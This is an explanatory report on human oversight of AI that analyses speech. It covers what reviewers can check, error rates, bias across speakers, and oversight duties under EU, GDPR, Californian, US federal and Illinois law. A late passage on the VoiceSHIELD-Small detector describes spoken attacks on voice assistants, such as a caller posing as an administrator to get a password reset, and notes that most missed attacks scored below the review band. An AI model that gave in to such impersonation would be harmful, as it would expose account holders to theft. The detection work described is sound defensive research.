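# Human oversight and deployment guidelines for AI that analyses speech

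## What speech-analysis systems infer and where people review them

A speech-analysis system is software that takes live or recorded speech and returns a transcript, summary, alert, label or score. Emergency dispatchers, doctors, police officers, asylum officials, recruiters and customer-service managers use such systems. The provider builds or supplies the software, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on its callers, patients or applicants. Because an output can affect whether an ambulance is sent or a job applicant is rejected, laws and guidelines commonly call for human oversight, meaning any arrangement by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. One common form is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must examine an output before it takes effect.

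Reviewers need something to compare the output with. They can check a transcript against the recording, but it is much less clear what would make a label such as "frustrated" wrong. Both can come from the same few seconds of sound because speech, unlike text, unavoidably carries cues to accent, health and social identity along with the words, as Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*.

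### What a reviewer can check

| Output | Example of use | What can settle whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript or summary | Clinical note, police report | The recording |
| Event in a call | Cardiac arrest alert for a dispatcher | The recording, for what the caller described; later facts, for what had happened |
| Speaker identity | Telephone banking, forensic comparison | Later facts, where other evidence shows who spoke |
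| Language or dialect | Choice of interpreter, asylum claim | The recording, for the language; later facts, often missing, for the speaker's origin |
| Emotion | Rating of customer-service calls | Nothing agreed |
| Health condition | Screening for depression or Parkinson's disease | Later facts, from a clinical examination |
| Deception | Screening interview | Later facts where they surface; otherwise nothing agreed |

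Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025), a taxonomy of speech tests, includes this measure. A reviewer with enough time can count the same errors by ear. Summaries are harder to check because the reviewer has to know the whole conversation to establish that a sentence is a hallucination (content that nobody said) or that something important is missing. A doctor who uses an ambient scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, will in practice compare the draft with her memory unless she replays the audio. What counts as a correct transcript also depends partly on convention. Developers often test against reference transcripts with the repetitions and hesitations removed, and Lin, Tsai and colleagues note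 in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) that these may not represent people who stutter as they would wish.

When a system detects an event such as a cardiac arrest, the recording provides only part of the evidence. A dispatcher can replay the call and hear the words "she's not breathing", but only the ambulance crew or the hospital can confirm that the heart had stopped, and they do so after the dispatcher has made a decision.

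Researchers know who spoke in laboratory recordings, but a reviewer in the field who listens to two recordings is making a second comparison, uncertain in the same way as the software's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* and find no support for the idea that each person has a stable, unique "voiceprint". Emotion, fatigue, illness, ageing, deliberate disguise and the recording equipment all change a voice, and different speakers can sound alike.

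Anyone who speaks a language can check whether a system has identified it correctly. Dialect and origin are harder to review, partly because the developer chooses the categories. The accent test in *MSU-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with several speakers, requires the model to pick from 15 labels, including Welsh, Slavic and South African, with no "other" option. None of the labels fits someone from Lagos or Istanbul. Yang and colleagues also cite work in which relocation shifted speakers' vowels over many years, so even a correct accent label describes how someone speaks now and may not show where they were born.

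Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as tone of voice. The right answer might be what the speaker felt, what the speaker meant to express or what listeners heard, and these do not always match. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, analysed 6,902 Italian clips in which 431 speakers had acted one of seven emotions on instruction. Each clip had judgements from five listeners. A single listener named the acted emotion 66.4% of the time, and the most common of the five votes matched it for 79.1% of clips. These judgements could be checked against the actors' instructions. An ordinary business call has no such answer key, according to *What the Waveform Knows* (2026), a paper on a speech-analysis tool for recordings of these calls.

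What speakers felt is even harder to infer. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings and tested them against speakers' own reports. On unscripted monologues, agreement was close to zero for activation (calm to excited) and about 0.3 for valence (negative to positive), where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Valence agreement rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 on content that a language model had rated as highly significant to the speaker, so observers' labels have some value. But a supervisor who replays a call and agrees that the customer sounds angry is only adding another observer's judgment, which doesn't establish whether the customer was angry.

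Health inferences are easier to check, at least in principle. A voice biomarker is a measurable feature of speech that serves as a sign of a health condition. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026) lists screening, diagnosis and monitoring among the uses, for conditions that include Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and depression, and describes the available clinical datasets as few and often incomplete. A reviewer cannot tell whether a patient has Parkinson's disease by listening to the recording again, but an examination may show it. However, deployers tend to examine the people the system flagged. Unless they also examine some of the others, they will not find the cases the system missed.

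Reviewers are least equipped to check deception scores. *I Told You So!*, a study of what people believe about cues to lying, reports that people tell truths from lies with about 54% accuracy, just above chance, and that nearly three quarters of the 158 supposed cues in one meta-analysis were unrelated to lying. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites earlier research showing that police experience does not significantly help, though structured interviewing and content-analysis methods can raise human accuracy to around 70%. Researchers also have trouble establishing the truth, and the meta-analysis *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) found that reported accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher where nobody could verify who had lied.

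Good performance on one of these outputs is weak evidence of good performance on any other. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which compared audio models, found that models that did well on emotion or speaker comparison did not necessarily detect synthetic speech reliably.

### One call, and the points where a person can step in

Suppose a man rings an emergency number because his wife has collapsed. His phone compresses the sound, a television is on nearby, and the dispatch centre stores the audio. Software separates speech from silence, distinguishes the speakers and transcribes the words. A second model then checks the transcript for signs of cardiac arrest.

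People don't normally review the intermediate stages, and errors in one carry over to the next. A badly transcribed sentence limits how much of the caller's meaning later models can recover. Different companies often build these stages, and Lin and colleagues observe that this leaves affected speakers with no clear place to seek a correction.

The dispatcher receives the result as an alert during the call and as a draft summary afterwards. People can then intervene at seven points.

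1. An alert that the dispatcher may ignore. The screen shows a suspected cardiac arrest; she can start resuscitation instructions or carry on with her own questions. This costs little time, but it gives her nothing to review when the system stays silent.

2. Referral of uncertain cases. The deployer sets a band of middling scores and sends those calls to a senior colleague. There is a price in unfinished work. Yang and colleagues describe a 1972 study of examiners who compared voices by eye from printed spectrograms. Under forced decisions they wrongly matched speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly excluded them about 13%. The researchers estimated that a "no opinion" option would have cut those rates to 2% and 5%, with a decision in only 74% of comparisons. Somebody has to deal with the other 26%, and errors that the system makes with high confidence never enter the band.

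3. A second independent opinion. A nurse listens to the call and reaches her own view before she sees the alert. If she sees the alert first, the opinion is no longer independent.

4. Approval before use. The draft summary stays out of the incident record until the dispatcher signs it. This is human-in-the-loop review in the strict sense, and its value depends on whether she has the time and the audio to check the draft.

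5. Later sampling. A quality team draws calls at random each month, including calls without an alert, and compares them with hospital outcomes. The couple in the kitchen gain nothing from this, but it is the obvious way to find what the system misses.

6. Appeal. The caller or the patient disputes the record or the decision. To do so they must first know that software played a part. Lin and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest the task itself as well, meaning whether a label is a defensible measure of the thing it names, even when the system scores well at predicting it.

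7. The power to switch the system off. A dispatcher might do this for one call, or the deployer for the whole centre. Either way the staff need to be able to work without it.

Several of these depend on an audit trail that stores the source audio, the AI output, each human change and the name of the person who made it. If the centre keeps only the signed summary, nobody can tell afterwards whether the dispatcher corrected the AI output or even read it.

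### Terms for counting errors

In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 emergency calls concern a cardiac arrest, so the base rate (the share of all calls in which the condition is present) is 1%. The system flags 8 of those 10 calls, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) is 80%. It leaves 891 of the other 990 calls unflagged, so its specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged) is 90%. It wrongly flags the remaining 99, so dispatchers receive 107 alerts, of which 8 are true. The positive predictive value (the share of flagged calls that are true cases) is about 7.5%.

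More than nine in ten of the alerts a reviewer handles are false, although the system is right about most calls. The two arrests it missed are among the 893 calls that raised no alert.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, a dispatcher might sign a summary that has the wrong house number, or hear gasping on the line but move on to the next question because no alert appeared.

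### Why errors fall unevenly across speakers

All these rates are averages that hide considerable differences between speakers. Lin and colleagues reviewed more than 400 studies of bias in speech technology and traced where these differences arise.

Speech recognisers make more errors with some accents and dialects because their training recordings favour prestigious varieties of a language. Besides struggling with unfamiliar sounds, recognisers learn which word sequences are likely, so they wrongly correct valid dialect grammar, such as the habitual "be" of African American English. Commercial recognisers also transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. In medical dictation, where error rates are higher for accented speech, the errors can include wrong drug names and doses.

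Speech systems often fail people with speech disabilities before any word reaches the recogniser. When someone who stutters blocks on a word, speech-detection software can mistake the pause for silence. A person with dementia may need to pause mid-sentence to plan the rest, and a turn-taking program treats the pause as the end of the turn and interrupts. Training data also contains very little stuttering or dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by poor muscle control).

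Illness and age alter the voice, so a bank customer whose voice has changed since enrolment may fail the identity check and lose access to the account. A health detector can learn to recognise a group of people instead of a condition if the condition is more common in that group within the training data. The reported accuracy of COVID-19, dementia and Parkinson's detectors fell markedly once researchers controlled for such differences between groups.

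The same background noise reduces accuracy more for some groups of speakers than for others, and noise-removal software can add its own distortions. Telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

These differences also weaken the review points. Referral relies on the system's confidence scores, and in speaker verification those scores become badly misleading for under-represented accents, even where the system still separates speakers well. A wrong match with a high confidence score is not referred to the senior colleague. Better engineering cannot remove every such gap. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can correspond to the same probability in each group and also produce equal error rates at every threshold, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more for each use.

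A reviewer may compound a system's bias. Lin and colleagues cite the argument that people who act on a biased output are more likely to blame the speaker than the system. A deployer can check for bias by computing sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, but only if it has records of which group each speaker belongs to. Lin and colleagues also cite a survey of 66 open speech collections, more than a third of which had no information even on speakers' gender.

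## What the law requires of human oversight

Laws give human reviewers two different roles. Under some, a decision that a person has properly reviewed does not count as automated, so many of the safeguards no longer apply. Under others, the safeguards apply whether or not a person has reviewed the decision, and they include having a competent reviewer.

A hypothetical bank illustrates the difference. Its call-centre software calculates a distress score from the pitch, loudness and pace of each customer's voice, and flags high scores on the agent's screen. At first the bank uses the flag only to pass callers to a specialist team. Later it also shows the flag to loan officers, who take it as a sign of money trouble when the same customers apply for credit.

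### How the EU sorts voice systems

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts AI systems mainly by what their providers intend them to do. It prohibits a short list of practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk uses, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most systems alone. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. All other emotion recognition is high-risk, and deployers must also notify the people exposed to it, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain.

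The ban applies to inferring emotions in the workplace, so it protects the bank's call agents but not its customers. If the software scores both voices, the bank must keep the agent's side of the call out of the analysis unless it has a medical or safety reason to include it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a call centre may not track its employees' anger by voice, but the workplace ban does not stop it from tracking customers' anger.

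The table below applies the Act to some common voice systems. Where possible, it follows the examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| What the system does | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers an employee's emotions from her voice | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Infers a customer's emotions from his voice | High-risk, with notice to the customer |
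| Infers emotions from typed text alone | Not emotion recognition; high-risk only if another listed use applies |
| Guesses a caller's age or gender from the voice | Notice to the caller; not high-risk on that ground alone |
| Sorts people by a health condition inferred from the voice | Probably high-risk, since the draft lists a system that does this from the way patients walk |
| Classifies emergency calls | High-risk |
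| Evaluates job applicants | High-risk |
| Works like a polygraph for police or border officials | High-risk |

### Tone of voice and transcribed words

The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, which is personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes pitch and loudness but not the meaning of a sentence.

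A model that scores the shake in a customer's voice as they say "I can't keep up with the payments" is performing emotion recognition. A model that labels the customer distressed from the transcript alone probably is not, although the label is the same. For this reason, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat sentiment analysis of written text as outside the ban. The draft classification guidelines make a similar distinction for AI companions, which can become high-risk if their providers intend them to infer feelings from voice or video calls. Transcripts are less clear-cut than typed messages because software has to process the voice to produce them. A tool that analyses both words and tone falls under the definition of emotion recognition.

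This distinction depends on the type of data, not the harm to the caller. A wrong "distressed" label on a loan file does the same damage whichever model produced it. The distinction still makes some sense, because a reviewer can check words against the recording more easily than they can check a tone score.

The draft limits the supplier's ability to avoid the definition by calling the score something else. It interprets "emotions or intentions" broadly, and it treats a finding that someone shows an angry attitude the same as a finding that he is angry. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting a raised voice or a whisper, unless someone uses that to infer an emotion. A loudness meter would therefore fall outside the definition unless the bank used it to find upset customers. If the supplier instead sold the score as a screen for depression,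 it might fall outside emotion recognition but within another high-risk category, biometric categorisation by health.

Another example in the draft is very close to the bank's first use. A call centre analyses tone, pitch and volume to gauge customers' satisfaction or to decide when to route an angry caller to a human agent. Under the draft, this is high-risk whether or not the system can identify the customer. The bank's software was therefore already high-risk in its first use, before any loan officer saw a flag.

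The draft justifies this strictness on the grounds that the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and generalise poorly, and that people express emotion differently across cultures and situations.

### A reviewer does not change the category

According to the European Commission's draft, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The supplier therefore could not avoid this category by arguing that its software only advises an agent or a loan officer, who always makes the decision, because adding a reviewer does not change the software's purpose. Once a system is high-risk, the Act requires human oversight.

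Human involvement can count towards one exemption. A provider may show that a system on the list poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. How people use the system can be evidence of this, but writing a human review step into the instructions is not enough on its own. The exemption is never available for profiling, meaning automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's behaviour, health or economic situation. A distress score is such an evaluation, so the bank's supplier cannot claim the exemption.

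The draft treats a product split into modules as a single system if the modules together materially influence decisions about individuals. For example, one module might transcribe the call, a second score the voice and a third apply the routing rule. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note, highlights the draft's position that a restriction in the terms of use is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses. A supplier that advertises "spot frustrated callers" therefore can't rely on a clause that forbids emotion recognition.

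A drawback is that this puts a tool for transferring calls under the same duties as a tool that sways loan decisions, which may discourage some harmless uses. But the alternative would be easy to abuse, because any provider could write "a human makes the final decision" in its manual, and a regulator would have to watch people at work to find out whether it was true.

The guidelines are not final yet. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the 2 February deadline. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. According to a Legal 500 note, the Commission had not adopted one by 20 November. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, though market authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

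### What the bank must tell its callers

The deployer must notify people. The European Commission's final transparency guidelines define the deployer as the organisation that takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it uses it, even if it has no technical control over the system. If a bank hires a contractor to answer its phones under the bank's responsibility and control, the bank is still the deployer, and individual call agents are not.

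The bank must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than when the exposure begins. On a telephone line, this presumably means a spoken message before the analysis starts. A joint account holder who joins halfway through would need to hear it too. The Act lets a deployer use speech, writing, standard icons or a combination, provided that the notice is clear and accessible to people with disabilities. A deaf customer who calls through a relay service may need the notice in text.

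The same duty applies when a deployer analyses recordings afterwards. This is a problem for a bank that runs new emotion recognition software on last year's calls, since the greeting on those calls will not have mentioned it. The safest course would be to contact those customers first.

The AI Act requires the bank to disclose only that an emotion recognition system is operating, not why. Data-protection law separately requires the bank to explain its purposes, and it can combine the two notices. Police and other authorities do not have to give notice where the law permits them to use such systems to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, subject to safeguards.

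The guidelines state that notice does not make the analysis lawful. Notice also does little to correct an error. *Label Me This* (2026), an analysis of the guidelines by the American law firm Jones Walker, points out that a label on AI-generated content shows how the content was made, not whether it is true or who is responsible for it. Similarly, a caller who hears that the bank analyses emotions doesn't learn her score or who will act on it.

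### What the provider must build

For high-risk systems, the Act puts the first set of oversight duties on the provider. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) summarises the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover human oversight as well as risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, and accuracy and security. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to do the following:

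1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions. The bank's staff would need to know how often the score is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for older callers or second-language speakers.

2. Remain aware of automation bias. The Act names this tendency explicitly. A provider might add a warning to the screen or cover the subject in training material, though neither would prove that an agent on her sixtieth call of the day is still thinking about it.

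3. Interpret the output correctly. An agent might take a score of 0.8 to mean that the caller is 80% likely to be distressed, when the number may only rank him above most other callers.

4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. This requires a button that removes the flag, and a way to withdraw it from any other screen on which it has already appeared.

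5. Intervene in the system or stop it safely. If the scores go wrong one morning, calls still have to reach someone.

The provider must build oversight measures into the product where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. How demanding they should be depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 14 enables people to intervene but does not generally require them to examine each output before it takes effect, so it falls short of strict human-in-the-loop review. The Act comes closer to this for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum. No such rule covers emotion recognition, although emotions are harder to verify than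 identity.

### What the deployer must staff

The bank's duties are mainly in Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

"Authority" is probably the most demanding requirement in this list. Suppose a loan officer can approve a flagged applicant, but has to justify each approval in writing and answer for any loan that goes bad, while refusing needs no explanation. She has the formal power to disregard the flag but strong reasons not to use it. Support matters in a similar way, because an agent with four minutes per call and no access to the recording cannot do much checking, however well the bank has trained her.

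The deployer must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. These may not be an audit trail, because a log of flags doesn't have to show what the officer did with them. Six months may also be too short for a customer who learns of the flag a year after the bank refused her loan.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, weakened the AI Act's duty concerning staff's general knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level, as Legal 500's note explains. The separate requirement that people assigned to oversee high-risk systems be competent is more specific, so a bank that relied on a general online course to meet both would be taking a risk.

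The bank must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If a decision based on the system's output significantly affects a customer, Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Whether the bank could give a good explanation depends partly on its suppliers. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with compliance and software teams from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined recruitment tools built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The company that builds such a tool is responsible for compliance, but the model's developer may withhold technical information the company needs. The deployer then struggles to oversee the system meaningfully, and the applicant bears the consequences. Punzi and colleagues analysed the legal requirements but did not measure how often this happens. Call-centre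 software built on someone else's speech model would have the same weakness. The Omnibus is meant to address this problem by requiring written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

Official detail on what good oversight looks like is scarce. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the May draft covers only classification and that guidance on compliance will follow. Technical standards are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. A company that follows such standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. For now,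 a bank cannot look up how many flagged calls one person can reasonably review in an hour, or how to test whether that person is catching mistakes.

### Which duties apply now

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Notice to people exposed to emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems, including human oversight |
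| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. As a result, the bank must already tell callers that it analyses their emotions, but for another year or so the AI Act will not require it to assign a competent person to oversee the analysis.

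Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but Legal 500's note mentions no final date for private deployers. A bank that buys an established product in 2027 and doesn't change its design could apparently use it for years without being subject to the Act's oversight requirements. It is uncertain how long that would last in practice, since suppliers often update speech models and someone will have to decide which updates are significant.

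The lists of banned and high-risk uses look stable for now. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, and many said the same of the high-risk list. Their main reason was a lack of experience with the rules, so their view is not evidence that the lists cover the right uses.

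### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European data-protection law already limits what the bank can do with its flag. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

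Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article simply by having an employee approve every output. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold these scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA refused to disclose the details and argued that only the lenders made decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

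The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have applied to the agency, because it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

In the bank's case, moving a caller to a specialist team probably has too small an effect for Article 22 to apply. Refusing a loan has a large enough effect, and the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If an outside supplier calculates the distress score and loan officers refuse nearly everyone who is flagged, the calculation may count as the decision even though the officers sign the refusals. If the bank calculates the score itself, the SCHUFA reasoning applies less clearly, and the main question is whether the loan officer's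 review is genuine.

The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Records of how often officers depart from the flag would be evidence, but officers might rarely depart from an accurate flag because they have checked it and agree with it. It would be stronger evidence of reliance if they also approved flags after two seconds, or without opening the customer's file.

A right to contest the decision also has to work for this type of output. The customer might say that she had a cold, or that she was upset about a death rather than money. A reviewer can at least consider what these facts mean for the loan.

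### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written a more exact definition into its rules on automated decision-making technology. The definition covers technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

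- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The first and last conditions resemble the AI Act's requirements, but under the Act the bank remains subject to the high-risk rules however good its loan officers are. In California, the software falls outside the definition if the officers satisfy all three conditions, so the bank would have no duty under these rules to notify customers before using it, let them opt out or answer their questions about how it used the technology.

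Much superficial review would fail the second condition. A loan officer who sees a distress flag and an "approve" button, but no income or repayment history, is not analysing other relevant information. An officer who has the whole file on screen but never reads it also fails the condition, although this is much harder for an outsider to prove.

These rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The bank's call routing would fall outside the rules because it neither provides nor denies any of these. Its loan decisions would be the type the rules cover, but California's privacy act exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act regulates, including much of what banks hold about their account and loan customers. The rules would be more likely to apply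 to a large letting company that used the same distress score to choose tenants.

A business covered by the rules can decline to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An appeal protects a tenant less than human review before the decision, because the flat may have gone to someone else by the time she wins.

### US federal agencies and Illinois therapists

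In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 on the use of AI by federal agencies. The memo treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. "Principal" is a broader test than "solely", because a system may be high-impact even when an official makes the final decision, if its output is the main reason for that decision.

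The memo covers a federal agency that lends money to small businesses after a disaster, but not a private bank. If the agency's telephone line flagged distressed applicants and staff relied mainly on the flags to decide who received a loan, the agency would have to follow the memo's minimum practices. It would have to test the system before use, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. It would also have to train operators well enough to interpret the output and act on it, and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Where appropriate, affected applicants would have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. If the agency used the flag only to shorten the wait for upset callers, it could reasonably argue that the system was not high-impact, but the AI Act would still class a comparable private system in Europe as high-risk.

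Some American states instead regulate AI use in a single profession, as California's SB 524 does for police reports. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, restricts AI in therapy. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and other supporting tasks, but they need the client's written consent if the tool works from a recording or transcript of a session. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients.

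Illinois lets AI draft a treatment plan or recommendation if the licensed professional reviews and approves it, but bars AI from detecting emotions or mental states, with or without review. A therapist can compare a draft plan with what she knows about the client and reject the parts that are wrong. She could also disagree with software that labels the client's voice as anxious, but the law does not let her use that software even if she reviews its output.

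The bank is not offering therapy when it transfers an upset customer to a specialist team, so the Illinois law does not apply to its flag. It would apply if a licensed counsellor on the team held therapy sessions by telephone. The bank would then have to switch off the distress score for those calls, even if the counsellor checked every flag herself.

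## What researchers, professional bodies and developers recommend

Laws on oversight leave many practical details open, such as which scores a person should review, what to log and when staff should switch a system off. Researchers, professional bodies and developers have filled in some of these details with voluntary guidelines. Few come with evidence that following them reduces errors, so for now they are mostly informed opinion.

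### Two early statements

Computational paralinguistics is the automatic analysis of speakers' traits and states, such as personality, emotion or speech disorders. In *Ethics and Good Practice in Computational Paralinguistics*, Batliner, Hantke and Schuller (2022) observed that people in this field had contributed little to the ethical debate about AI. They proposed rules of good practice, which include choosing the right performance measure, accounting for how well the data represent people, and making models interpretable. The choice of performance measure matters to deployers as well as researchers because, at the 1% base rate in the earlier emergency-call example, a system that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate.

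*Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes 12 guidelines for people who build and use commercial products, covering communication, consent, calibration and contingency. A company that followed them would avoid presenting a predicted emotion as fact, and would ask people to opt in before it measured anything. People could refuse without losing access to something important, such as a job. The company would also test the system separately on relevant groups, let people delete measurements that identify them, and tell them who is accountable for the outcome.

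For consequential uses such as mental healthcare and recruitment, Hernandez and colleagues recommend giving predictions to an expert operator, for example a clinician or interviewer. The operator needs time, support and enough awareness of the situation to make sense of unexpected behaviour, and must be prepared to take personal responsibility for the decision. The researchers warn that experts are still subject to automation bias.

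They also suggest that systems make weaker claims. A car's safety system could report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness", and an image label could read "perceived sadness". The equivalent for speech might be "long pauses" instead of "depressed". A reviewer can check the weaker claim, although she may well draw the stronger conclusion herself.

Hernandez and colleagues concede that free choice is hard to guarantee in hiring or exam monitoring, because one side has so much more power. They suggest using the software to help interviewers conduct better interviews rather than to select candidates. That makes each error less serious, but an applicant who wants the job still has little reason to feel free to refuse the analysis.

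### Logs, borderline scores and excluded uses

In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a model from their company, Emvo, that detects spoken attacks on voice assistants, such as a caller claiming to be the system administrator and asking for a password reset. They advise deployers to log every decision with the raw probability behind it, send borderline scores (they suggest 0.4 to 0.6) to a person, and have people evaluate critical decisions such as suspending an account.

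The log is clearly useful because it lets staff work out later what would have happened at a different threshold. The review band is less convincing. In the researchers' main test, the model missed 7 of 300 malicious clips, and the miss rates they report at several thresholds imply that at least six of the seven scored below 0.2. Someone who reviewed only scores between 0.4 and 0.6 would therefore have caught at most one of the missed attacks, though she might have cleared the single false alarm, a harmless clip in which two people spoke at once and one had a non-native accent.

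The recordings were also made in a studio by voice actors, so the scores may be distributed quite differently in telephone calls. A deployer would have to find its own range of scores for referral and, as with any referral rule, sample the calls outside it.

Ranjan and colleagues rule out some uses, including law-enforcement decisions, health assessment and any situation where a missed attack could do permanent damage. That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with their advice on which threshold to use for financial transactions, since a bank cannot always recover stolen money. The exclusions have no legal force, because Emvo released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the software for any purpose.

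### Fallback, escalation and refusal in speech recognition

Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, focus on speakers whose languages and dialects speech recognition software handles badly. They want deployers to write rules for what happens when recognition fails, and a release checklist that states when nobody should use the system.

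Cunningham and colleagues criticise systems that fall back to English-only responses when they cannot follow a speaker who switches between languages. If a housing office's telephone system could not follow a caller switching between English and Twi, a Ghanaian language, a better fallback would be an interpreter. An escalation rule might transfer the call to a person after two failed corrections, so that the caller doesn't have to keep repeating himself. A refusal rule would prevent the system from transcribing certain speech at all. The researchers argue that communities may have good reasons to refuse transcription, including privacy, cultural protocol and resistance to surveillance.

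They also propose an audit before release:

1. Define the setting, the language varieties, the expected users and the level of risk.
2. Build a test set that includes mixed languages, idioms, polite forms and requests that the system should refuse.
3. Recruit fluent evaluators from each community and someone to compute the technical measures, plus a local expert in the subject if the stakes are high.
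4. Label the failures by type, for instance a wrong word, a changed meaning or a lost mark of respect.
5. Let community evaluators settle disagreements and record their reasons, then decide what the developer must repair.

The third step affects who counts as a competent reviewer. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a Twi expression that can be praise in context but sounds insulting when translated literally. Even if the transcript is perfect, a reviewer who speaks only English would see no error and might record an insult in the caller's file. In Yoruba, tone can change which word someone has said, and a standard word error rate may not reflect how serious a tone error is.

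Nobody has yet tested this framework empirically. Small communities may be unable to supply a full panel, in which case the researchers recommend making a narrower claim about where the system works.

### Labelling what the software measured

*What the Waveform Knows* describes Caption Studio, a prototype for analysing recorded speech whose interface marks each output as measured, derived or unavailable. In one example, the dashboard shows that the software separated the speakers by pauses, without comparing their voices. A manager who sees this has reason to doubt the speaker labels, particularly if people talked over each other.

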